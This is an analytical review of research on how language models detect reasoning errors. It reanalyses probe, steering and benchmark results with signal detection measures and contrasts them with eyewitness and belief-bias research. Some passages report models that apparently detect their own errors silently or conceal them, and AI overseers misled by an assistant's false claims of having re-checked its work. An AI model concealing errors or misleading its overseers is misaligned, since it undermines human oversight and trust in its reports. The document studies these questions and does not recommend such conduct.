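Even a close match between planted and natural errors may not be enough. Wu and colleagues trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. One in five of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model's rates were 83% and 20%.

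For multiplication, the program that planted errors could reproduce more than 95% of the natural errors exactly, so unfamiliar kinds of mistake alone do not explain the drop. Wu and colleagues attribute it to context. A model makes a natural error where it assigns the wrong step a high probability, so it probably has little evidence against that step. A program can plant the same wrong number where the model would have got the step right.

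Wu and colleagues did not grade needless corrections, so they report hit rates without false-alarm rates. A constant readiness to announce mistakes cannot explain why the Qwen model recognised 94% of one kind of error and 8% of natural errors. But the meaning of the 8% depends on the missing false-alarm rate. If the model also announced a mistake after 8% of correct steps, its d′ for natural errors would be 0, meaning it could not tell them from correct steps. If it did so after 1% of correct steps, its d′ would be 0.92. The training included many correct solutions, which should have discouraged needless corrections, but the published results do not show by how much.

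### What a probe can pick up

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of detection inside the models. They compared two sets of runs that ended in the right answer. In one set the thinking was intact, and in the other it had followed a planted error to a wrong conclusion. They averaged the activations over the text of the final answer and trained a probe to tell the two sets apart. In the best layer of each model, the probe's AUC was at least 0.996 on both GSM8K and MATH500.

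This is almost perfect, but the sets differ in much more than whether the model had recovered from an error. One contains a wrong calculation, a wrong conclusion and an opening that GPT-5 wrote. On GSM8K, the probe also worked well almost from the first layers, where it seems more likely to be detecting superficial features of the text than a judgement about arithmetic. A control in which GPT-5 wrote an opening without an error would remove the difference in who wrote the opening.

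In an appendix, the researchers respond to the objection that the probe detects only the style of corrupted reasoning. They applied it to runs where the model had followed the planted error to a wrong final answer. It classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with about 99% of real recoveries. They describe the lower figures as close to the 50% a random classifier would give, and conclude that the probe responds to successful recovery.

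Intact runs are a better comparison than a random classifier. A probe this accurate should classify almost no intact runs as recoveries, but it classifies about two thirds of failed runs as recoveries. Much of what the probe detects therefore seems to be the planted error. It classifies real recoveries correctly at a higher rate than that, so it also detects something else.

Their second reply is stronger. They trained a new probe to distinguish recovered runs from failed ones. Both groups contained planted errors, so the presence of an edit can't explain the probe's AUC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH500. But the activations still came from the final answer, which was correct in one group and wrong in the other. The probe might be picking up whether that text was correct or how hard the problem was. Activations taken right after the wrong calculation, before the model wrote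 anything more, would be better evidence that it had detected the error.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied errors that models made on their own. Their probe predicted which of Qwen2.5-3B's chains would have wrong answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. In a separate comparison using just the first step, the probe reached 0.79 and a text-only classifier reached 0.59. They interpret this as the model detecting its own errors and concealing them.

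A probe could get the same result by recognising hard problems. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. Treated as a d′, that difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65. The estimate is rough because only 18 problems were suitable, but much of the 0.95 probably reflects differences between problems.

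Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the models' reasoning. Steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model writes, raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Asking the model to try again lowered it by 3 points, and choosing among several chains by their probe scores generally did worse than taking the most common answer. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

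That conclusion is a little too strong. In the most drastic test, blending in activations from a correct chain reduced one model's accuracy to zero, and an intervention that breaks the model is poor evidence about what the signal normally does. But the results illustrate that a researcher can predict errors from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that information to correct them.

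### Better detection or more objections

Phan and colleagues had more success with steering. Their critique vector is the average activation in the recovered runs minus the average in the intact runs. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The vector therefore affects recovery, which a probe alone could not establish.

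It is less clear what the vector changes. The researchers looked for the words most closely associated with it and found "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". These words would fit a model that had become better at finding errors, but also one that had become more inclined to object or to solve the problem again.

They also tested the vector on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Adding the vector raised accuracy on flawed solutions by about 5 percentage points for all four models. Accuracy on correct solutions sometimes fell, including for Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that steering can cause a model to revise correct reasoning, but they consider the drop insignificant because overall performance still improved.

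Overall performance can improve even if error sensitivity stays the same. For example, a checker might have a d′ of 2 but be somewhat biased against reporting errors.

| Criterion | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 64% | 95% | 79.4% |
| 0.50 | 69% | 93% | 81.2% |
| 0.35 | 74% | 91% | 82.7% |

Moving the criterion from 0.50 to 0.35 raises accuracy on flawed solutions by 5 points and average accuracy by 1.5 points. Moving it to 0.65 lowers both. The results from Phan and colleagues are similar. Adding the vector raised overall accuracy on ProcessBench by 1.8 to 2.5 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

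The appendix tables give only overall accuracy and the F1 score, which combine performance on flawed and correct solutions, so they are not enough to calculate d′ and c for the real models. ProcessBench also requires the model to name the right step, so its accuracy on flawed solutions is not a hit rate. These results therefore don't distinguish better detection from a lower threshold for reporting errors.

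Other details of the steering experiments give mixed evidence. In one example, unsteered Qwen3-4B objected to a correct solution about buying CDs, and the steered model accepted it. A lower threshold for objecting would not remove a false alarm, although a single example is weak evidence when the model samples its text at random. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, a vector derived from MATH500 raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.2 points at a strength of 0.4 but 1.7 points at full strength. Either a threshold that had moved past its best position or general damage from strong steering would produce this rise and fall.

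### Changing the error and changing the expectation

Some of the best evidence for silent detection comes from older experiments by Yee and colleagues on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They increased a number in a correct chain by either 1 or 101, using the same problems and positions for both, then deleted everything after that number and let the model continue. If a model ignored the chain, the size of the error would make no difference.

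The table gives the results for GSM8K. A recovery is silent here if the annotators found no clear correction in the text, such as a comment, a new calculation or the right number directly after the error.

| Model | All recoveries, +1 | All recoveries, +101 | Silent recoveries, +1 | Silent recoveries, +101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 98% | 28% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 90% | 65% | 88% |
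| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 79% | 29% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. For Claude and Llama, nearly all of the increase came from silent recoveries, so at least some of those depended on the wrong number. The models may still have solved the problem again, but something about the larger number must have made that more likely. Such recoveries could involve good error sensitivity, even though Yee and colleagues count them as unfaithful.

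GPT-4 visibly repaired 51% of the small errors and 81% of the large ones. Its false-alarm rate is unknown, but both sizes of error would have the same intact chains as their control, so the rate cancels out when one d′ is subtracted from the other. If GPT-4's criterion was the same for both sizes, its d′ was 0.86 higher for the large errors.

In another experiment, Yee and colleagues varied how much evidence the text contained against the error. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of the errors when the correct number had already appeared in the question or the chain, 79% when the error was in a newly calculated number, and 26% when the wrong number appeared twice. A model that always re-solved the problem from the question should have recovered about equally often in all three conditions, unless the problems differed in difficulty. But GPT-4 could have corrected a miscopied number just by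 copying it again, and a repeated error might have outweighed the model's own calculation without being harder to notice.

Yee and colleagues also tried to make the models expect errors. In one condition, they replaced ten non-numerical characters earlier in the chain, which left the arithmetic unchanged. Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, Llama's from 42% to 52% and GPT-4's from 79% to 83%. In another condition, they told the models to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes. This barely changed the total recovery rate for GPT-4 and Llama, but the share of visible repairs rose from 52% to 65% for GPT-4 and from 3% to 16% for Claude.

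Neither change gave the models new evidence about the altered number, so the higher rates could reflect a lower criterion. The instruction might also have made the models check each step more carefully, which would improve their error sensitivity. Yee and colleagues planted an error in every chain in these experiments, so they could not use false alarms to distinguish these explanations.

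## Whether reporting an error shows discrimination or readiness to object

Some published error-detection scores omit the false-alarm rate, and others combine it with successful detections into one number, so neither kind shows how readily a model objects.

### What the ProcessBench score hides

Phan and colleagues tested their critique vector on ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the errors are their own mistakes rather than planted ones. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each faulty solution, and a tested model must identify that step to get credit.

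The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions (*a*) and the accuracy on correct solutions (*b*):

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

This F1 differs from the more familiar one in machine learning, which combines precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a model can't score well by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Zheng and colleagues chose it for this reason. But swapping *a* and *b* leaves F1 unchanged, so a low score does not show whether a model objects too often or too rarely.

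| Model | Problems | Accuracy, faulty | Accuracy, correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 42.5% | 7.8% | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GSM8K | 7.7% | 100% | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 69.9% | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | OlympiadBench | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |

The two small models have almost the same F1, but Llama-3-8B reported an error in 92% of the correct GSM8K solutions and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in none of them. The two large models have identical F1 scores, although one reported errors in 30% of the correct solutions and the other in 6%.

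F1 also changes when only the criterion changes. Checkers A and B from the earlier example, both with a d′ of 1.53, would each have an F1 of 72 if the score ignored the location of the error. At the same d′, a criterion of 0 gives an F1 of 78 and a criterion of −1.28 gives 46. An unbiased checker with a d′ of only 1.17 would also get 72, even though it is worse than A and B at telling faulty solutions from correct ones.

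Converting the two accuracies into d′ and c doesn't work either, because accuracy on faulty solutions requires identifying the exact step and so is not a hit rate.

Readiness to object can strongly affect the measured accuracy of a process reward model, which gives each step a numerical score. Zheng and colleagues took the first step that scored below a cutoff as the reported error. On OlympiadBench, replacing a cutoff chosen on GSM8K with the best cutoff for OlympiadBench raised the accuracy of Skywork-PRM-1.5B on correct solutions from 26.0% to 47.5%, while its accuracy on faulty solutions went from 15.4% to 15.3%. The new cutoff flagged far fewer solutions, which would normally lower accuracy on faulty ones. That accuracy probably held steady because a checker that objects too readily often flags a good step before it reaches the bad one, and so loses credit for errors it would have caught.

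The accuracy on faulty solutions sets a lower bound on the hit rate. With the log-linear correction, the d′ of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on GSM8K is at least about 1.4. Llama-3-8B's hit rate could be anywhere from 42.5% to 100%, which puts its d′ between about −1.6 and 1.4. The Qwen model therefore probably discriminates better, although the two models nearly tie on F1. These bounds assume equal-width curves and apply to a majority vote over eight answers. With one answer per solution, the Qwen model's accuracies were 0% and 20%, perhaps because many of its answers were unusable.

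### A 4% detection rate

Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* (2026) tested eleven Anthropic and OpenAI models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 30 problems by corrupting each model's own chains in four ways. Saffarini's companion paper on the same data, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, lists these as wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step.

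In one part of the audit, models had to give two answers, one that followed from the corrupted chain and one worked out from scratch. By Saffarini's measure, 56.1% of these trials were faithful. The rate was 67–69% for the newest large models and 35–42% for the smallest. In another part, models judged whether the corrupted chain contained an error. They reported one in 4.1% of 1,320 trials with a hint and in 1.5% of 330 trials without a hint.

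Saffarini describes detection as being at floor for every model. But the meaning of the 4.1% depends on how often the models reported errors in intact chains, and the abstracts of the two papers don't give that rate. If it was also 4.1%, d′ is 0, and the models' verdicts contain no information about the corruption. If it was 0.5%, d′ is about 0.84. That is still poor, but a model with this d′ would pick correctly 72% of the time in a forced choice between a corrupted chain and an intact one. The criterion is extremely strict in both cases, at 1.74 and 2.16 respectively.

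Finding out would take only 330 intact chains, one for each model and problem. A researcher could expect about 14 false alarms in the first case and about 2 in the second.

The rate of reported errors was nearly three times as high with the hint. As with the warnings that Yee and colleagues gave their models, the increase could reflect more careful checking or a lower criterion for reporting an error. The comparison is also uncertain, because 1.5% of 330 trials is only five reports.

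Saffarini also reports the opposite result when the chains followed a fixed template of "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3". Apparent detection rose above 95% because the task had become string matching. Saffarini recommends giving the model its real, multi-paragraph chain instead.

If corrupting a templated chain leaves a visible mark, a model can get a high d′ without checking any reasoning, by flagging the marked chains and accepting the intact ones. The false-alarm rate might not reveal this artefact. Harmless edits made by the same procedure would reveal it, because a model that relies on the mark should flag those too.

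### Judges that also saw intact chains

Mittal and Arike (2026) measured both rates in *C2-Faith*. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step of each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges read the steps up to that point and decided whether the altered step followed. In a second run, they judged the original step instead. In a separate task, they looked for an error in the whole solution, with and without the alteration. The d′ and c values below follow from the published rates.

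| Judge | Task | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One step | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One step | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 | −0.54 |
| o4-mini | One step | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole chain | 89.3% | 54.9% | 1.12 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Whole chain | 88.4% | 49.3% | 1.21 | −0.59 |
| o4-mini | Whole chain | 94.2% | 40.4% | 1.81 | −0.66 |

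When judging single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 12 percentage points more of the bad steps than GPT-4.1 did, but the two have the same d′. Under the equal-width model, DeepSeek's higher hit rate comes entirely from a greater readiness to object.

When GPT-4.1 judged whole chains instead of single steps, its hit rate rose from 83% to 89%, but its d′ fell by almost half. Half the chains had 13 steps or more, and each step is another opportunity to object, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can both rise even as the judge gets worse at telling corrupted chains from intact ones. Some of the hits may also have been lucky. GPT-4.1 named the altered step in only 57.6% of the corrupted chains, and in another 31.7% it objected to a different step. Those objections count as hits here, but ProcessBench would count them as failures.

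GPT-4.1 was also among the models in Saffarini's audit, where detection was at floor. If its sensitivity were the same in both studies (d′ = 1.12), a hit rate of 4.1% would imply a criterion of about 2.3, three standard deviations stricter than in the whole-chain task, and false alarms on only 0.2% of intact chains. A shift that large seems a less likely explanation than a difference in the planted errors or the prompts. But without Saffarini's false-alarm rate, we can't determine how much of the gap is due to sensitivity.

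A judge can accept most intact chains and still discriminate poorly. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, examined a metric that counts a correct answer only if a language-model judge approves the chain behind it. They took 720 solutions with correct answers from two reasoning models and used fixed editing rules to make several altered copies of each. Three judges assessed every copy three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows how often the judges rejected each version.

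| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| One number changed mid-chain | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Final answer changed | 82% | 66% | 29% |
| Final answer changed throughout the chain | 75% | 46% | 38% |

d′ is about 0 for all three judges when a number in the middle of the chain is changed, and 2.4, 2.5 and 0.7 when the final answer is changed. A general reluctance to object can't explain this pattern, since the first two judges objected often when the final answer was wrong.

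Spreading the wrong answer through the chain (last row) damages the reasoning more, yet it made V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 less likely to reject the solution. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly assess whether the chain agrees with its final answer, which would explain the drop. R1-distill, the judge that the metric's creators used, rejected more of these copies.

The result for mid-chain numbers should be read with some caution. The researchers did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some edits may have been in side calculations where they had little effect. A judge could also notice such an edit, see that the rest of the chain recovers, and approve the solution anyway, so a d′ of 0 for its verdicts doesn't prove that it missed the edit.

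### When an earlier repair changes the verdict

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether a model's earlier work changes its verdicts. They drew 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions from ProcessBench and asked three open models whether each contained an error. Any report of an error in a faulty solution counted as a hit, even at the wrong step, which makes d′ straightforward to calculate. These are the results with nothing else in the model's context:

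| Model | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.908 | 0.185 | 2.2 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.901 | 0.232 | 2.0 | −0.28 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.969 | 0.691 | 1.4 | −1.18 |

Ministral has the highest hit rate and the lowest d′. A study that used only faulty solutions would have ranked it first.

A false-alarm rate of 69% might also mean that many solutions labelled correct contained real errors. To check this, one of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms. In 41 the objection was wrong, in 8 a strict reader could defend it, and in 1 the original label looked mistaken. In one case Ministral called a multiplication correct but objected to how the step handled the units. Removing the defensible and mislabelled cases would lower the false-alarm rate to about 57% and raise d′ to about 1.7, which is still below the other two models' unadjusted values.

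In the main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave the model a context that already contained an exchange about a different problem, in which the model had audited a solution and then written a corrected version. The control was an exchange of the same length in which the model had only restated a problem. The request that followed was identical, character for character, in every condition. They tried five wordings of the request on each of three models, for 15 combinations, and used 465 of the correct solutions.

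The earlier repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. The criterion, c, was higher than with an empty context in all 15, meaning that the models became more reluctant to report errors. This rise remained significant in 13 combinations after correction for multiple comparisons, while no change in sensitivity, d′, remained significant.

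This doesn't establish that d′ stayed the same, because the test for d′ is less powerful. The formula for c includes a factor of one half that the formula for d′ lacks, so when the sampling errors in the two rates are independent, the standard error of a change in d′ is twice that of a change in c. A change in d′ therefore has to be twice as large as a change in c to reach the same level of significance. The estimate of d′ also rose in 13 of the 15 combinations.

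The rates for the main wording show how the two measures moved. The changes in d′ and c below come from the rounded rates.

| Model | Change in H | Change in FA | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | −0.3 points | −2.8 points | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.6 points | −3.5 points | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −1.2 points | −6.5 points | +0.03 | +0.16 |

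For Ministral and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, both rates fell and the criterion (c) moved several times further than d′, as expected from a change in readiness to object. Qwen3.6-27B fits this pattern poorly because it lost almost no hits and its estimated gain in d′ was larger than its shift in c. Across all 15 combinations, though, the median shift in c was 1.85 times the size of the shift in d′. After allowing for the difference in standard errors, the evidence for a change in c is typically 3.7 times as strong as the evidence for a change in d′.

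Two further results support the criterion explanation. First, when Mazaheri and Mazaheri let the two Qwen models reason before giving a verdict, c rose by 0.09 and 0.06 while d′ changed by less than 0.01. The 95% intervals for the change in d′ run from about −0.08 to +0.09, so any effect on d′ is likely small. Second, the study did detect changes in d′ elsewhere. Telling the Qwen models that another task would follow the audit, such as repairing the solution, lowered their d′ in 13 comparisons that remained significant after correction. Those comparisons used all 929 correct solutions, so they had more power than the main test.

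These models did better when they became more reluctant to object. All three started with a negative criterion, meaning they leaned towards objecting, and the best value is 0 when faulty and correct solutions have equal weight. Balanced accuracy rose in every combination, but the rise remained significant after correction in only 6. With reasoning turned on, the false-alarm rates were already about 6%, and balanced accuracy did not improve.

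The effect may not extend to other models. The researchers kept only models whose false-alarm rates changed in response to explicit instructions to be strict or lenient, or to a plain restatement of the task. Two Gemma models failed this screen, and in one, the earlier repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. All five candidates were open models, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

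### Hits near 100%

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also conclude that a change in context moved the criterion, but their data make this harder to establish. They asked five models to act as overseers of an AI assistant that recommended restaurants. Each of the 19 tasks set several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and the recommended restaurant either met them all or failed exactly one. The overseer read excerpts from customer reviews, which always revealed the failure if there was one, and then had to accept or reject the recommendation.

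The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its choice. The accounts ranged from none at all to a description of checking each requirement, with a claim to have re-examined the one at issue. That claim was false whenever the restaurant failed the requirement. In half the trials, labels showed which restaurant each review described. The analysis covers 4,551 judgments.

More detailed accounts led the overseers to reject more good recommendations but did not persuade them to accept bad ones. When the reviews were unlabeled, false rejections by Qwen3-next-80B rose from 58% to 96%, while the hit rate for all five overseers together stayed near 100%. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase in false rejections to the criterion and write that d′ "does not collapse".

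(In this study a hit is a rejected bad recommendation, so a negative c means readiness to reject. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) counts the acceptance of a right answer as a hit, so there a *positive* c means readiness to reject.)

The pooled values of d′ support their claim, but the values for single overseers do not all agree. A published c and false-alarm rate are enough to work out d′:

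d′ = −2 × (c + z(FA))

The table applies this to two overseers, with the same log-linear correction as Chen and colleagues. All rows are for reviews without labels, and "full" means the most detailed account.

| Overseer | Account | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, pooled | None | 98.6% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| All five, pooled | Full | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | 95% | 37% | 1.9 | −0.61 |
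| Gemma-3-27B | Full | 100% | 58% | 2.2 | −1.29 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | None | 100% | 58% | 2.2 | −1.29 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | Full | 100% | 96% | 0.7 | −2.05 |

For Gemma, both rates rose, which fits a lower criterion. For Qwen3-next-80B, the overseer with the largest effect, the estimate of d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7, a collapse by the study's own formulas.

The pooled d′ did not fall only because hits rose from 98.6% to 100%, a difference of about four verdicts out of 285 bad recommendations in each condition. Had the overseers also caught the four they missed, the pooled d′ would have fallen from 3.2 to 2.7. Near the ceiling, z(H) changes so quickly that a few trials can determine whether sensitivity appears to rise or fall.

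The drop for Qwen3-next-80B is no more reliable. It caught all 57 bad recommendations in both conditions, so its estimated z(H) is the same in both and comes entirely from the correction. Any increase in false alarms therefore lowers the estimated d′. If its true hit rate was 98% without an account, a pure shift in criterion large enough to move false alarms from 58% to 96% would have raised the hit rate to 99.98%. Fifty-seven trials are too few to distinguish this from a hit rate that stayed at 98% while sensitivity fell sharply.

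Another of their measurements supports the criterion explanation better than d′ does. In 98% of their rejections of bad recommendations, the overseers named the requirement that the recommendation had failed, and this share hardly varied with the amount of detail. An overseer that had lost the ability to find errors and was rejecting almost everything should have named the wrong requirement more often. But the share is close to its ceiling, and it pools all five overseers. Violations that the overseers sometimes miss would provide a better test, and Chen and colleagues call for a test with hidden errors.

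They also count the benefit of labelling the reviews as a change in criterion, which seems wrong. With the most detailed account, labels cut Qwen3-next-80B's false rejections from 96% to 65% and raised its d′, calculated as before, from 0.7 to 2.0. Without labels, the overseer can't tell which restaurant a bad review is about. In signal detection theory, new information that helps to distinguish good recommendations from bad ones should raise sensitivity. The overseers' stated reasons fit this too. In about 60% of their false rejections without labels, they said they couldn't connect the evidence to a restaurant, and they never gave this reason with labels.

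But labels did not remove the effect of the detailed accounts. Qwen3-next-80B's false rejections still rose from 25% to 65% as the accounts became more detailed, and Gemma's from 5% to 30%. Missing labels can't explain these increases, so a stronger inclination to reject remains a plausible explanation. Two Claude models changed little, with or without labels.

### Steering a verifier's strictness

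Researchers can also change how readily a model objects by altering its activations, as the earlier work on the critique vector attempted. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* with models that check a solution paragraph by paragraph. The reasons Qwen3-8B gave for its mistakes often looked like justifications for a verdict it had already reached, so the researchers searched for that verdict in the activations at the line break just before each paragraph of checking.

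To build a "strict" vector, they ran the checker 16 times on each of 500 faulty solutions and kept the solutions where it sometimes found the faulty step and sometimes accepted every step. The vector is the average activation before a correct rejection minus the average before a mistaken acceptance. They built a "lenient" vector from correct solutions in the same way, taking the average before a correct acceptance minus the average before a mistaken rejection.

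On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, adding the strict vector at its most effective setting made Qwen3-8B accept 33.3% fewer faulty solutions. Adding the lenient vector made it reject 56.5% fewer correct ones. When applied to every solution, each vector improved one kind of accuracy but reduced the other.

A moving criterion would produce this trade-off, but that doesn't exclude a change in sensitivity. The strict vector comes from comparing runs that found an error with runs that missed it, so it could contain a signal for "this step is wrong" as well as one for "object". In one example, the unsteered checker accepted a faulty simplification. With steering, it recalculated the expression and gave the correct result, which a stronger tendency to object wouldn't produce by itself.

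The size of the trade-off could help to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Without steering, Qwen3-8B rejected 17% of the correct MATH solutions. It identified the right step in 58% of the faulty ones, so it accepted at most 42% of those. If it accepted between 20% and 42%, and the strict vector moved only the criterion, cutting those acceptances by a third should raise false alarms from 17% to between 25% and 28%. A smaller rise would suggest that steering had improved sensitivity, and a larger one that it had reduced it.

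Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model to be more critical, and their results show that F1 can rise even when average accuracy falls. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the prompt raised accuracy on faulty solutions from 17.9% to 22.2% and lowered accuracy on correct ones from 96.4% to 76.7%. The model located about 9 more errors but rejected about 38 more correct solutions. F1 rose from 30.2 to 34.5 because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower number, while the plain average of the two accuracies fell from 57% to 49%.

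Zhou and colleagues developed VerifySteer to avoid the trade-off. It first uses a probe on the checker's activations to estimate whether the solution is correct. In the two-way version, it then adds the strict vector when the solution is probably wrong, the lenient vector when it is probably right, and neither otherwise. With the more critical prompt, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 22.2% to 27.1% for faulty solutions and from 76.7% to 83.4% for correct ones.

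If ProcessBench required only a yes or no, a single shift in criterion could not raise accuracy on both correct and faulty solutions. But it requires the exact step of the error, so a more lenient checker might also gain accuracy on faulty solutions by objecting too early less often. The probe offers a simpler explanation for the rise in both accuracies. It was trained on solutions with labelled errors, and it provides evidence about each solution that the checker's verdict had not fully used. A cutoff that moves with this evidence is no longer just a criterion, and the checker and probe together can have a higher d′ than the checker alone.

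## Why subtracting one rate from another can mistake bias for sensitivity

Subtracting the rate at which a model reports errors in intact chains from the rate in corrupted ones removes only part of its general readiness to object. If a model reports an error in 69% of corrupted chains and 31% of intact ones, the difference of 38 percentage points still partly reflects that readiness. The table shows a checker whose d′ stays at 1 while its criterion becomes more lenient.

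| c | H | FA | H − FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| −1.0 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| −1.5 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

The checker tells corrupted chains from intact ones equally well in every row, yet the difference falls by almost two thirds because the hit rate soon approaches 1 while the false-alarm rate keeps climbing. A researcher who saw only the difference of 0.14 and assumed an unbiased checker would estimate its d′ as 0.34. Subtraction can also reverse a ranking. A better checker, with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of −1.5, would score 0.21 and seem worse than the checker in the first row.

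Balanced accuracy also shifts with the criterion, because it equals (1 + H − FA) / 2. When Mittal and Arike tested judges on single steps, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the same d′, but H − FA is 71 points for GPT-4.1 and 65 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2014) point out in *When more data steer us wrong* that when two conditions differ only in bias, a larger sample makes a spurious difference in accuracy more likely to reach significance. Replications repeat the mistake and make researchers more confident in it.

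### When subtraction is right

Subtraction is exactly right under one theory of how a checker works. Suppose the checker either recognises which kind of chain it has been given or has no idea and guesses. It recognises a share *D* of the corrupted chains and the same share of the intact ones, and it reports an error in a share *g* of the rest. Then

H = *D* + (1 − *D*)*g*

FA = (1 − *D*)*g*

and H − FA = *D*, however often the checker guesses "error". This is a threshold model, in which an error is either detected or guessed at. Changing *g* moves the checker along a straight ROC with a slope of 1. In the theory with two overlapping normal distributions, evidence comes in degrees and the ROC is curved.

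The shape of the ROC is therefore evidence about which correction to use. The next table compares a threshold checker (*D* = 0.38) with a normal-distribution checker (d′ = 1). They have the same hit rate when the false-alarm rate is 0.31.

| FA | H, threshold model | H, normal distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

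Near the middle of the plot, the two theories' predictions differ by only a few points, too few for a small study to detect. To choose between them, a researcher needs some conditions in which the checker objects rarely or almost always.

A straight ROC justifies subtraction only if its slope is 1. Suppose a checker can recognise errors but can never be sure that a chain is sound. Its false-alarm rate is then *g*, and the right correction is *D* = (H − FA) / (1 − FA). The earlier formula for answer changes, *r* × (1 − *s*), is a model of the same kind, because it treats reliance and repair as all-or-nothing events. In the earlier example, where 30% of answers would change on a rerun and 35% changed after a planted error, this correction gives 7%, while subtraction gives 5 points. The corrected figure is higher because some of the answers that the error would have changed were going to change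 anyway.

Dividing one rate by the other has the same problem. A constant ratio of hits to false alarms also implies a straight ROC, this time through the origin. For a checker with a d′ of 1, the ratio is 2.2 at a criterion of 0 and 7.0 at a criterion of +1.5, so a checker that rarely reports errors looks far more accurate than it is.

Psychologists studying eyewitnesses ran into this problem when they compared police lineups that show all the photographs together with lineups that show them one at a time. In a meta-analysis of 72 tests with 13,143 participants, the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications was 7.72 for photographs shown one at a time and 5.78 for photographs shown together. By 2013, about a third of US police precincts were using the one-at-a-time method. Rotello and colleagues then looked at studies that had traced full ROCs, with a total of 5,411 participants. None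 found that witnesses were more accurate with the one-at-a-time method, and all found some evidence that they were less accurate. The method mainly made witnesses less willing to pick anyone.

### Believable conclusions

The closest precedent for corruption tests comes from research on human reasoning, where a dispute over subtraction has run since 2010. It concerns belief bias, the tendency to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it follows. Many people accept this argument, for example:

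> All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, since things other than flowers could have petals.

In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard, in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, crossed the two factors. Half of their arguments were valid and half invalid, and half of each kind had believable conclusions. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, gives these acceptance rates for the study:

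| Conclusion | Valid | Invalid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% | 18 points |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 46 points |

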